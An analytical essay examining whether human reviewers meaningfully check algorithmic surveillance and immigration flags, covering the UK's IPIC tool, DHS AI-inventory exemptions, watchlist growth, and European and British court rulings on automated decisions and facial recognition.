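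Police officers in London meet the person before they decide whether an alert was right. An American detective who gets an arrest warrant based on a photograph may not meet the suspect until after the arrest, when admitting a mistake is much more embarrassing.

### One click to accept

In Britain, the interface of an immigration tool may make it harder for officials to reject its recommendations. The Home Office, which runs the immigration system, uses the tool, called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), to suggest which case officials should consider next and what action to take. The campaign group Privacy International obtained manuals and other documents about IPIC after a long freedom of information effort, and the Guardian reported on them in November 2024.

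Critics say officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept it. The training manuals support this for one important kind of recommendation, a proposal to return someone to their home country. An official who rejects the proposal has to tick boxes for the reasons and write an explanation. An official who accepts it only has to click "accept" and confirm that other Home Office systems contain the update.

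The Home Office says IPIC is a rules-based tool that makes work more efficient, and that a caseworker reviews every recommendation on its individual merits. When the Guardian asked whether the design encouraged officials to accept recommendations, the department declined to comment.

The size of the imbalance depends on the workload. Suppose that explaining a rejection takes five minutes and that a caseworker receives 40 recommendations in a day, half of them wrong. Explaining all 20 rejections would take her an hour and 40 minutes, on top of the time she spent finding the errors. If she also has to finish a set number of cases, she has a good reason not to check the recommendations too closely.

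Asking officials to explain why they reject a recommendation can show developers where the tool goes wrong, and it can stop officials from ignoring the tool out of prejudice or habit. But asking them to explain acceptances would be just as useful for finding out why they agreed with a bad recommendation.

The manuals show that the form's design gives caseworkers an incentive to accept proposals, but they don't prove that caseworkers accept them without thinking. Conscientious caseworkers might often reject proposals and write the explanations, and the tool might usually be right. Only evidence about caseworkers' decisions could show whether they follow the incentive.

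### What separates the cases

The four systems differ in how much time the reviewer has, what evidence she can consult, and what it costs her to say no.

| | Time | Independent evidence | Cost of rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| European passenger data | In Germany, at most about 43 minutes per case on average | Details that can show whether two records describe the same person | Unknown, but a mismatch in identity is easy to justify |
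| Lavender | About 20 seconds, according to one source; the army says analysts examine targets independently | A check of the target's sex, according to the source; disputed by the army | Pressure to approve targets, according to RUSI |
| US face recognition | Often days or weeks | Alibis, phone records, fingerprints and height, which police often fail to check | Losing a lead and having to find another |
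| IPIC | Unknown | The person's immigration file | A written explanation for rejecting a proposed return |

Reviewers need more than 20 seconds to investigate a stranger's life, but time alone is not enough. In the American cases, detectives had time to check an alibi or a man's height and still arrested the wrong person.

The outcome also depends on whether the reviewer can answer the question she is given. She can usually find out the same day whether a passenger is the man named in an alert. She may have no way to find out whether a man is a militant, and without an answer she is likely to fall back on the score. This helps explain why passenger screeners reject so many flags, but it can't be the whole explanation, since American detectives also face a question about identity. Screeners must compare the records before anything happens to the passenger, whereas a detective with a match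 and an unsolved case already has what looks like an answer, and looking for contrary evidence can only take it away.

Rejecting a flag can have drawbacks for the reviewer other than punishment. The caseworker has to spend a few minutes writing, and the detective loses a suspect. A reviewer may also fear blame if she dismisses someone who later turns out to be dangerous. That fear is probably weaker when she can point to two different dates of birth than when she has only her own judgment that a threat was a joke.

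Four cases can't establish how much each of these conditions contributes, especially when the evidence about them is so different. Europe's passenger figures mostly concern the easiest kind of flag, so they don't show that human review works in Europe and fails elsewhere. Germany could provide a much better test at little expense. It already reviews every case that its patterns produce, 4,615 in 2025, and it could publish how many its staff passed on and how many led the police to evidence of a crime. If reviewers rejected most of the useless pattern flags, defenders of human review would have evidence, which they now lack, that people can correct unfounded pattern flags as well as mistaken name matches.

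## Does a human step make surveillance systems and lists easier to expand?

Critics also charge that putting a person at the end of the process helps surveillance spread. Better figures from Germany would show whether reviewers catch bad predictions, but they would not settle this charge. Surveillance could spread in two ways. An agency might avoid legal safeguards by arguing that a person makes the decision and the software only assists. Or a quick sign-off might let an agency turn flags into names on a suspicion list with almost no effort. Exemptions from safeguards are documented, but the effort spent on each name mostly isn't, so the evidence for the second way is limited to arithmetic and a few numbers that governments disclosed in court or that were leaked.

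### What counts as "a principal basis"

American federal agencies follow the Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025), which the White House budget office issued in April. It calls a use of AI "high-impact" when the software's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that has legal force or otherwise significantly affects people's rights or safety.

The following requirements apply only to systems with the label. Before using the system, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data quality and effects on privacy and civil liberties. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and arrange suitable human oversight. People affected by its decisions should get a timely human review and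 a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system.

So a lot depends on the phrase "a principal basis", which the Biden administration's earlier memorandum also used and which this memorandum doesn't explain further. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* interprets it as covering any important factor in a decision, even if it isn't the predominant one. On that reading, the threat score is plainly a principal basis for the invented analyst's decision to put the football fan forward, since she read little else.

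Under the memorandum, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so having a reviewer does not by itself take a system out of that category. But a reviewer still helps an agency argue that its system isn't high-impact, because the more of a decision the agency can credit to the reviewer's judgment, the less it has to credit to the software. An agency could make this argument honestly if its analysts spent an hour on each flag, but it can make the same argument if they spend two minutes, and the memorandum doesn't require it to measure what they do.

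The memorandum presumes that a use is high-impact if it identifies criminal suspects, matches faces, monitors social media or tracks people's locations for law enforcement, or if it assesses the risk posed by foreigners who want to enter or stay in the country. An official can rebut the presumption by sending a written explanation to the agency's chief AI officer.

The rules also have gaps unrelated to reviewers. They exempt intelligence agencies and pilot projects of limited scale and duration from the minimum safeguards. Their definition of AI leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people, which would probably exclude much of what the Xinjiang platform did. The safeguards would not apply to the football fan's agency, so it would never need to argue about principal bases.

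### Addresses and alerts

The Department of Homeland Security does have to make the argument. It published an inventory of its AI uses in January 2026, and FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted the active ones. The department classed 51 as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". If all 51 high-impact uses were also in the presumed categories, officials lifted the presumption in 46 of 97 cases, or 47 percent. If some were not, the share was higher.

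FedScoop reported that the department's reason for most of the 46 was that the software plays a supporting role. Two examples show how broadly that reason can be applied.

ELITE is a tool from the software company Palantir that uses generative AI to extract information from criminal records and warrants for officers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to the inventory, ELITE is exempt because it produces only "normalized address data" (addresses in a standard format), which is not a principal basis for any consequential decision. Reporting on how officers use the tool suggests it has a larger role. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises a user guide obtained by the news site 404 Media. According to the guide, ELITE fills a map with potential deportation targets and gives each address a "confidence score". Agents can use the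 map to pick neighbourhoods for raids. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* likewise describes a tool that identifies targets and directs enforcement.

Both descriptions could be accurate. If ICE already has a removal order for a man, the order is the reason for arresting him, and ELITE only helps officers find him. If officers choose a street because the map shows many targets there, the map is a principal basis for the raid, and the raid affects everyone who lives on the street. The inventory's reason fits only the first use. The department both describes the use and judges whether it is exempt, so a narrow description is enough to produce an exemption.

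The other example is a network of camera towers on the border, made by the defence company Anduril. The software detects something in the picture, works out whether it is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. According to the inventory, as Froude quotes it, the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect". Froude answers that agents cannot scan the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. She seems right about the dispatch, since nobody would have gone without an alert. The alerts' influence on arrests is less clear, because an agent who looks at the picture can tell a cow from a man, and what he finds on arrival is better evidence than the alert.

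Neither of these stated reasons mentions a reviewer, although software can only support a decision if someone else makes it. The department was more explicit about human review in its December 2024 inventory. Just Security found that the department cleared the towers because an agent reviews the output before deciding anything, and cleared ICE tools that translate and extract information from emails and phones for the same reason. The department had at first presumed that every immigration use affected people's rights, but dropped that presumption in many cases after applying the "principal basis" test.

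This is good evidence that officials use the human step to justify exemptions, but it doesn't show that they do so increasingly often. The share of active uses with the label that triggered safeguards was 25 percent in both December 2024 (39 of 158) and January 2026 (51 of 205). The number of uses outside the safeguards grew from 119 to 154, about as fast as the department's total number of active AI uses.

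### The label did not stop Mobile Fortify

Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counts 35 law enforcement uses that the department classed as high-impact, so Froude's claim that it has declined to class its immigration enforcement tools that way is too broad. An ICE tool for real-time translation, which the department had cleared in 2024 during development, apparently has the label now.

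The most important exception is Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents check people's identities against government records by photographing their faces and scanning their fingerprints. An agent always holds the phone, so the department could have tried the argument it used for the towers, but it classed the app as high-impact for both ICE and Customs and Border Protection.

The label changed very little in practice. Agents had been using the app since May 2025. By January 2026, according to FedScoop, ICE had not finished the impact assessment, set up a fail-safe, completed its monitoring plans or given people a way to contest a result. The memorandum allowed this by giving agencies a year to comply. Meanwhile, Hendrix writes, 404 Media documented a raid in which the app misidentified the same woman twice. ICE had described the app's results as a "definitive" determination of immigration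 status, which is close to admitting that they are a principal basis for what agents do next.

Mobile Fortify spread without an exemption, which complicates the critics' claim that exemptions help systems spread. An exemption can speed up deployment only if the safeguards it removes could have slowed it.

### What happened after the deadline

The one-year deadline passed on 3 April 2026, and any high-impact use without the required safeguards should have stopped by then. This was about as close to an experiment as is available on this subject. If systems labelled high-impact had been shut down while exempted ones kept running, the exemptions would clearly have been worth having.

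The department didn't post an update until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that by then the department had filled in most of the missing sections. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked what had been happening with these systems between April and July. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions.

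Some of the changes supported the critics' concerns. Customs and Border Protection moved an app that lets travellers verify their own identity from high-impact to exempt without giving a reason, and deleted the risk information it had already published. The department also exempted a visa database that officers search with facial recognition, explaining that it served as an advanced search function and was not a principal basis for any decision. ICE had declared its tool for capturing and analysing licence plates operational in September 2025, but in the update it called the tool a pilot, which can exempt it from the safeguards, and removed the risk information.

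Some changes went in the other direction. The Transportation Security Administration's "Answer Engine", a screening tool, was moved up to high-impact. After seven years of use, ICE retired the Hurricane Score, which had rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The score was a high-impact system, so the burden of the safeguards may have contributed to its retirement. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guesses that it hadn't helped ICE as intended.

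Outsiders can't tell from the inventory which of these explanations is right. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) makes roughly this complaint, and concludes that the department and ICE have failed to meet even the minimal transparency standards that the Trump administration set. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that federal auditors found in February that the inventory contained the required information, but the auditors were checking whether the department had filled in the form, which is a lower standard. For instance, when asked whether anyone monitors Mobile Fortify for harm to civil liberties, ICE wrote in the June version of its entry that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" and gave no results.

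EconoTimes also reports that an earlier audit by the department's inspector general found 66 AI uses that officials had left out of public reporting without formal justification. Leaving a system out of public reporting is a simpler way to avoid scrutiny than arguing about who makes the decision.

A newer rule may make that argument unnecessary. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports on a directive that took effect in September and lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its ban on improper "large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals". Under M-25-21, a chief AI officer who waives a safeguard must write a risk assessment for the specific system, report to the budget office within 30 days, renew the waiver every year and, where the law allows, publish a summary. Tom Bowman of the Center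 for Democracy & Technology says that the new directive's waiver needs no independent review, requires no notice to Congress or the public, and never expires. The waiver must be consistent with government-wide policy, so the conditions in M-25-21 should still protect the high-impact safeguards, but the department's own ban on mass monitoring seems easier to waive.

A department that had automated every decision could still avoid the rules through pilot status, late paperwork, omission or waivers. The human step is therefore one of several ways around them. Closing it would help, but an agency determined to use a system could find another.

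### How Europe words its exemption

Article 6(3) of the European Union's AI Act contains a similar exemption. The Act lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, including several in policing and border control. A listed system is exempt from that category if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not "materially influencing" the outcome of decisions. It must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past human decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The developer decides whether the system qualifies and must document that decision.

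"Materially influencing" sounds stricter than "a principal basis", because an output can influence a decision without being one of the main reasons for it. The bigger difference is that the exception never applies to a system on the list that profiles people. Such a system is always high-risk, however small its role and whoever reviews it. Profiling here means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour, location or movements.

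If ELITE only copied addresses out of warrants, its developer could call that a narrow procedural task. A score for how likely a person is to be at an address looks much more like profiling, and if it is, the safeguards would stay in place however much human checking there was. The border towers are a harder case, because software that detects a human figure without identifying the person may not be evaluating a particular person.

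Europe's rule thus bases the safeguards for profiling on what the software does, which an inspector can examine, regardless of how much an official relies on it. The rule has not yet been tested, because an amending law of July 2026 postponed the duties for listed uses until 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028. The Act also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for national security, so a European in the football fan's position would be no better protected than the American fan.

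### What a quick signature does to a list

Exemptions determine which systems an agency may run, but the number of people on a list depends on how much work it takes to add each one. In the invented case, the model produces 200 flags a day, of which eight are correct. The table compares three ways of handling these flags. The careful reviewer again rejects 90 percent of wrong flags and 10 percent of correct ones.

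| Treatment of 200 flags | Working time | Names added | Names added per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | None | 200 | No limit |
| 2 minutes 24 seconds each, all confirmed | 1 shift | 200 | 200 |
| 15 minutes each, careful reviewer | 6.25 shifts | about 26 | about 4 |

A shift of nominal review produces almost fifty times as many names as a shift of careful review. But it produces no more names than having no reviewer, and it costs a day's wages. So the human step makes a list grow only if the agency would otherwise have had to review carefully or do without the software. If the agency could have added all 200 names automatically, the analyst slightly slows the list's growth.

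Which alternative is realistic depends on the rules for adding a name. For the American terrorist watchlist, the usual standard is reasonable suspicion. Government guidance from 2013, which leaked the following year, required officials to point to specific information and ruled out hunches and guesses, though it did not require concrete facts. A language model's score alone fits this standard poorly because it comes without reasons. Once an analyst has confirmed the score, it looks like an official's judgment based on an intercepted message. Her sign-off could be what allows a name flagged by the model to meet the standard, in which case the critics are right that it does more than slow the process. Nobody has published a nomination of this kind, so this mechanism is plausible but unconfirmed.

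The public information covers only the end of the process. According to figures the government disclosed in a lawsuit, agencies made about 469,000 nominations in 2013, and the screening center rejected about 1 percent of them. A high approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping, since earlier reviewers may already have weeded out the weak nominations.

The rejection rate is also a poor guide to how fast the list grows. Leaked documents put the list at about 680,000 people in 2013, and a court filing put it at about 1.2 million in 2017. Reason puts the latest count at close to 2 million, most of them foreigners. If each of the roughly 464,000 nominations accepted in 2013 had permanently added a new person, the list would have grown nearly as much in that one year as it did over the next four. Many of the nominations must have been for people already on the list, or the government must also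 have been removing many names.

The software that the FBI asked vendors about in March 2026 could further reduce the work of adding each name. In the wording Reason quotes, the software should predict "where additional relevant information may be derived across federated systems", meaning which other databases might hold something useful about a person. Reason interprets the request more broadly, as a search for AI that predicts who might be a terrorist. Even under the narrower reading, the software could lengthen the list, because part of the work of a nomination is gathering enough material to meet the standard, and a thick file looks more convincing to the next reviewer even if most of it is trivial. The software could also find information that clears someone, if the FBI set it up to search for that.

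One contract outside the watchlist suggests how cheap surveillance has become. Wilkinson reports that in September 2026 ICE awarded $125 million for services that would allow it to monitor a million people and spot potential crime and fraud in advance. That comes to $125 a person, enough for perhaps an hour or two of an analyst's time. ICE said it would assess any AI in the contract against the department's directive, which includes the waiver.

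### When software reads the messages

Language models cut the most time-consuming task, which is reading. The hypothetical analyst would need 5,000 shifts to read the day's million messages at her usual pace, but with the model she needs only one.

Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, makes this point about Section 702, the American law that allows agencies to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Agencies also collect the messages of Americans who write to those foreigners, as the football fan did. A generation ago, Guariglia says in Salon's *AI is raising the stakes in the government surveillance debate* (2026), "somebody would have had to read it and analyze it". Agencies could collect far more than they had people to read, which protected people even when the law didn't. Patel argues that language models erode the legal protections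 themselves.

A recent dispute over Section 702 shows how that might happen. When an official searches the collected messages for an American, the agency must log the search so that auditors can check it. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, the court that supervises the programme criticised the government for using filters to narrow broad searches down to particular Americans without logging this as a search. The ruling is secret and a critic wrote the article, so some details may be wrong. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has told Congress that more than 99 percent of the bureau's searches follow the rules, but that figure would leave out any filtered searches that were never logged.

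Under Section 702, a person typing a search triggers the safeguards, and software that does the narrowing for her may avoid them. This is almost the reverse of the Homeland Security cases, where a person's involvement helps a tool escape the safeguards. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, proposes human observability as the threshold test for whether automated steps in this surveillance are valid. If a court considered only what people can see, a model could read a million messages without raising any legal question until the analyst opened the first of her 200. Legal protection would begin only when she looked, so the agency would have a reason to show her as little as possible.

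The case of Israel's Unit 8200 suggests that surveillance expands when reading takes less staff time. In 2025 reports on the unit's language model, an intelligence source said that AI tools helped not only to prevent attacks but also to track human rights activists and Palestinian building work. An agency short of readers would probably not have assigned them to building sites. This is one anonymous source's account of AI tools in general, and it doesn't show how many people the new model added to any list. As far as the reports show, the growth came from the reduced work of monitoring, and no one needed a human reviewer to make it acceptable.

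### Would the lists have grown anyway?

The growth in government lists that critics attribute to the human step could instead happen because politicians want more people on them, agencies share more data, or officials rarely remove names.

Political demand is currently the easiest to see. In 2025 the White House issued a memorandum, NSPM-7, that directed the security agencies to focus on threats including "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity". The FBI's request to vendors says the screening center supports this work, although one of the references is probably to an older directive with the same number, according to Reason. A wider definition of a threat makes more people eligible for the list, even if the software and analysts stay the same. As in Xinjiang, it also makes careful review less useful, because an analyst may correctly find that a man is hostile to capitalism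 and so fits the definition.

The explanations predict different patterns of watchlist growth. Reason reports that fewer than 10,000 Americans were on the watchlist when President Trump's second term began. If that number climbs sharply before the FBI has bought any predictive software, the software can't be the cause. If it climbs only afterwards, and mostly through nominations that began with an automated flag, the critics' case becomes much stronger. Demand and cost also affect each other. "What's the point of collecting terabytes of data if you can't sift through it?" Kash Patel asked on Fox News.

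Agencies can use shared data to find candidates for a watchlist without any AI. The watchlist began in 2003 as a merger of lists that separate agencies already kept. The State Department has been labelling more foreign groups as terrorists. One group the administration has labelled this way, the International Anti-Fascist Defense Fund, pays bail and legal costs for people who call themselves anti-fascists and has received donations from Americans. Someone with the donor records could draw up a list of suspects in a spreadsheet. Reason suggests that such links could bring Americans onto the watchlist, but does not report that they have.

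Removal is the factor people most often forget when they explain why a list grows. If an agency adds *A* names a year and removes a fixed share *r* of the list each year, the list stops growing when removals equal additions, at *A*/*r* names.

length of the list = *A* ÷ *r*

If a list gains 10,000 names a year and loses 5 percent of its names a year, it settles at 200,000. Either doubling the additions or halving the removal rate would bring it to 400,000. Someone who knows only that the list doubled can't tell whether adding names became easier or removing them became harder.

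The American figures suggest that few people get off the watchlist by asking. The complaints procedure dealt with 289 watchlist inquiries from citizens and permanent residents in almost two years, while the list held nearly 2 million people. Most of them are foreigners abroad who may never learn that they are listed, so complaints can't do much to shorten the list. Outside scrutiny has weakened as well. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that examines counterterrorism programmes, published a report on the watchlist in January 2025. Within days, President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum.

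The order of events is also a reason not to attribute too much of the expansion to the human step. The watchlist grew by about three quarters between 2013 and 2017, before agencies had language models that could read intercepted messages well. Mobile Fortify was deployed in the field even though it was labeled high-impact. The evidence on exemptions shows that officials rely on the human role when they classify a tool, but not that they would have given up the tool if that argument had failed. It is plausible in theory that machine flags make each name less work to add, but the records that could confirm this are secret. To confirm it, the government would have to publish how many nominations began with a machine's flag, how long reviewers spent on them, and how many entries it added and removed each year.

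Agencies could also make the shortage of reviewers benefit the people on the list. If each entry lapsed after two years unless an analyst renewed it based on new evidence, the list would shrink whenever analysts didn't get to a case. The football fan, who was listed more or less through neglect, would then be removed if nobody reviewed his entry.

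## Can courts look behind the signature?

An entry that expired automatically would protect the football fan even if he did nothing. A court can protect him only if he brings a case and the judge can find out what the analyst did. Some law has to make it relevant that the analyst never opened the brothers' earlier messages, and someone has to produce the time stamps or question her under oath.

In Europe the reviewer's conduct often matters, because several laws restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. American judges usually start by asking whether the government has taken away something the Constitution protects. If they think it hasn't, the case can end before anyone considers what the reviewer did.

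### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects in only three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result.

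Police forces follow a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Its Article 11 requires EU countries to prohibit solely automated decisions that harm a person's legal position or otherwise significantly affect them. A law can authorise such decisions only if it gives the person the right to obtain human intervention. The article also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, religion or political opinion.

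Suppose a police force wants software to put 200 people a day on a list for stops and searches. If the software acts alone, the force needs a law that permits this, and each person must be able to ask for human intervention. If an officer clicks "confirm" 200 times, the force can argue that no decision rested solely on the software, so neither requirement applies. Regulators don't count token gestures as human involvement, but a log of confirmations doesn't show which were token.

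Europol and other EU agencies have their own regulation. Intelligence services fall outside both laws because the EU leaves national security to its member countries. A European counterpart of the invented analyst could therefore confirm flags in two seconds each without breaking either law. But if her service passed a man's name to the border police, their decision to stop him could fall under the directive.

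### A score that lenders almost always followed

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder to avoid Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for the data it held on her, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

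An intelligence analyst who says that she only passes on a lead is making the same argument, which the CJEU rejected. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The CJEU ruled that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision, which Article 22 prohibits unless an exception applies. Otherwise neither company would have to explain anything, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender would not know how the score worked.

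The CJEU relied on what normally happened to people with low scores, which is close to using a confirmation rate. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this factual finding made the score a decision. The judges did not examine a loan officer's file or ask how long anyone had spent on an application.

A high rate of agreement with the score is poor evidence of careless review, but it is better evidence of how much the score influenced the outcome, which is what the CJEU was measuring. Someone refused a loan needs an explanation of the score whether or not the loan officer was careful. One weakness of the test is that an agency whose reviewers rejected half of all flags at random could say that it did not draw strongly on them.

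It is uncertain how far the ruling helps people flagged by the police. It interprets the GDPR, not the Law Enforcement Directive, although the two bans are worded similarly. It also concerned two separate companies, and the court relied partly on their separation. A police force that runs its own software and employs its own reviewers holds all the information itself, so a claimant would have to rely on the argument about influence alone. A claimant's case is easier when one body scores people and another acts on the scores.

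The woman complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the CJEU gave its interpretation in December 2023. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law allows such scoring.

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

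### How much involvement is meaningful?

In Britain's version of these rules, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The same definition applies to the police.

The Act doesn't define how much human involvement is meaningful, and it lets a minister declare by regulation that particular kinds do or don't count. Still, its test is what the person contributed, which is harder to fake than a signature. If a real police analyst had as little time and information as the invented one, a court would have good reason to call her decisions automated.

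Failing the test has milder consequences than it used to. The Act replaced a general ban on solely automated decisions with permission subject to safeguards, and kept tighter limits mainly for sensitive data such as political opinions and biometrics. An organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for human intervention and contest it. The police can withhold these safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A force that used nominal reviewers would therefore fail both when it made the decision and when it reconsidered it.

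The EU is also debating Article 22, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objects that the European Commission wants to replace the general ban on automated decisions with a more permissive rule. The Commission also wanted to specify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

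The member states, meeting as the Council, have changed their position. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. Barczentewicz (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that by May the Council had a different text, which kept much of the Commission's rewrite but restored the words "right not to be subject", preserving the ban in principle. The Council moved the point about contracts to a recital, an explanatory passage that isn't binding in the way the law itself is. In Parliament, a joint draft of June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier committee text had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

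The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, and that once it does, Parliament and the Council must negotiate with the Commission. The October position might not keep the May wording on Article 22, since the Council changed its position on other points. In May it had deleted an article giving companies a legal basis for using personal data in AI, but in October it approved a version of that article.

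These drafts mostly concern when a machine may decide alone. Whether the rules cover nominal review depends on how little a person can do before the law treats the machine as deciding alone. The May text would leave much of that to the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators. According to Barczentewicz, the board would specify the criteria for profiling decisions under Article 22. He dislikes giving it this power because he thinks it interprets the GDPR too broadly, but a person facing a nominal reviewer would want a broad interpretation.

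None of this would directly change the rules for the police. The title of the May text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), lists the laws the package would amend, and the Law Enforcement Directive is not among them.

### Rules for the people who check passengers

In a case about airline passenger data, the CJEU went furthest in telling reviewers how to do their job. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's law on passenger data, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the CJEU whether the EU directive it implemented was valid. In June 2022 the CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it so narrowly that much of what governments had been doing became legally doubtful.

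The judges noted from the European Commission's figures for 2018 and 2019 that individual review found at least five out of six flagged people to be false matches. They concluded that the software makes a fairly substantial number of mistakes and that the system therefore depends on the review.

The court ruled that member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules. Reviewers need objective criteria for deciding whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and for checking that the automated processing did not discriminate. They must document their work so that others can check whether it was lawful. Where appropriate, the police must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion over the software's.

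The court also said that if someone challenges a decision that resulted from a match, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the software applied them. The person concerned must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at stake. A log containing only a name, a time and "confirmed" would not meet these requirements.

The court also held that the directive, by requiring the software to use criteria set in advance, rules out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human review. It added that nobody may be able to say why such a system matched a particular passenger, which could deprive him of an effective remedy. A language model that stays fixed once it is in use doesn't change its own criteria, so the first objection might not apply to it. The second would still apply, because a reviewer who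 can't find out why the model gave a message a high score can't explain the score to a judge.

The case was about the law, not a particular match, so no passenger won anything directly. It also meant the Ligue did not have to find a passenger who knew the software had flagged him.

### Two challenges to police cameras

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police after its facial recognition cameras scanned crowds in Cardiff. A lower court dismissed his claim. He had argued, among other things, that the force had not properly considered whether the software made more mistakes about women and ethnic minorities. The court was reassured partly because officers checked every match before anyone acted on it.

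In August 2020 the Court of Appeal disagreed. British public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their policies affect equality, and the judges held that a human check did not satisfy it. The duty concerns what a force finds out before and while it uses a system, and this force had never tried to find out whether the software was biased. The judges added that people also make mistakes, especially when identifying faces, which is why criminal courts treat eyewitness identification with caution.

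The manufacturer had refused to disclose its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges found this understandable but said it did not excuse the police, because a public body can't delegate its duty to a supplier. The secrecy therefore counted against the force, although nobody had proved that the software was biased. Bridges also won because officers had too much discretion and the force's data protection assessment was deficient. His remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully.

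In the next major case, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), Lord Justice Holgate and Mrs Justice Farbey instead upheld the live facial recognition policy of London's Metropolitan Police. According to *AI and Policing*, a post on the barristers' blog Panopticon, this was the first time in more than five years that the courts had discussed the use of AI in public decision-making.

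Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, was walking near London Bridge station in February 2024 when the cameras matched him to his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers doubted he was the man on their list but still detained him, questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

The officers were right to doubt the flag, but their doubts did little to help him. A police force could count his stop as a success for human review because the officers did not mistake him for his brother, but because of the flag he already had to prove his innocence. Review protects people in his situation only if a reviewer who doubts a flag lets them walk on.

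The court never ruled on how the officers had treated him, because the police settled that part of the case by paying him. They also withdrew the policy the officers had been following. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, still challenged the new policy, arguing that it left officers too free to choose why, where and against whom to use the cameras. The judges dismissed the claim, finding that the policy set clear limits on all three and provided for approval by senior officers.

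Nobody disputed the part of the policy that has officers check each match, so the judges did not have to consider how well those checks worked. They also had little evidence about practice. According to the High Court's press summary, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), they refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the cameras could cover, because the reports did not help decide whether the written policy was lawful. A well-drafted policy can survive this sort of challenge even if officers apply it badly.

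The claimants also brought no claim under the equality duty, the argument that had worked for Bridges, and did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* quotes the judges as saying that the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted". In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) considers that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026) reported on the day of the judgment, in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, that the decision was set to be appealed.

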